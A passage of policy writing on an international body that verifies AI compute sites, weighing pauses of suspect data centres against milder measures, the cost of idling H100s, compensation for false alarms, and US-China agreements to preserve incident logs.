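A pause still penalizes the owner before the body has reached a verdict, and a rival could use it to slow a competitor down. This is the best argument against a pause, and it may be decisive for a site that serves hospitals or banks. The body could order a milder measure there, such as limiting the connections between groups of chips, so that the site could keep serving its users. The cost to the warehouse is modest. At the two dollars an hour that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, idling 10,000 of them for 72 hours costs $1.44 million, and a training run can usually resume from its last saved copy. With the invented figures, a false alarm would survive the independent test about once in two and a half years, so the members could afford to compensate the owner.

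Washington and Beijing would be the most likely to refuse such an order at home. An order to preserve logs is easier to accept because it doesn't stop any activity, and the logs stay private until both sides agree to look. The two governments could try this without a treaty because they have already agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The think tank IFP has urged the US government to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. A promise to keep the records of any incident for 90 days would be a small first step.
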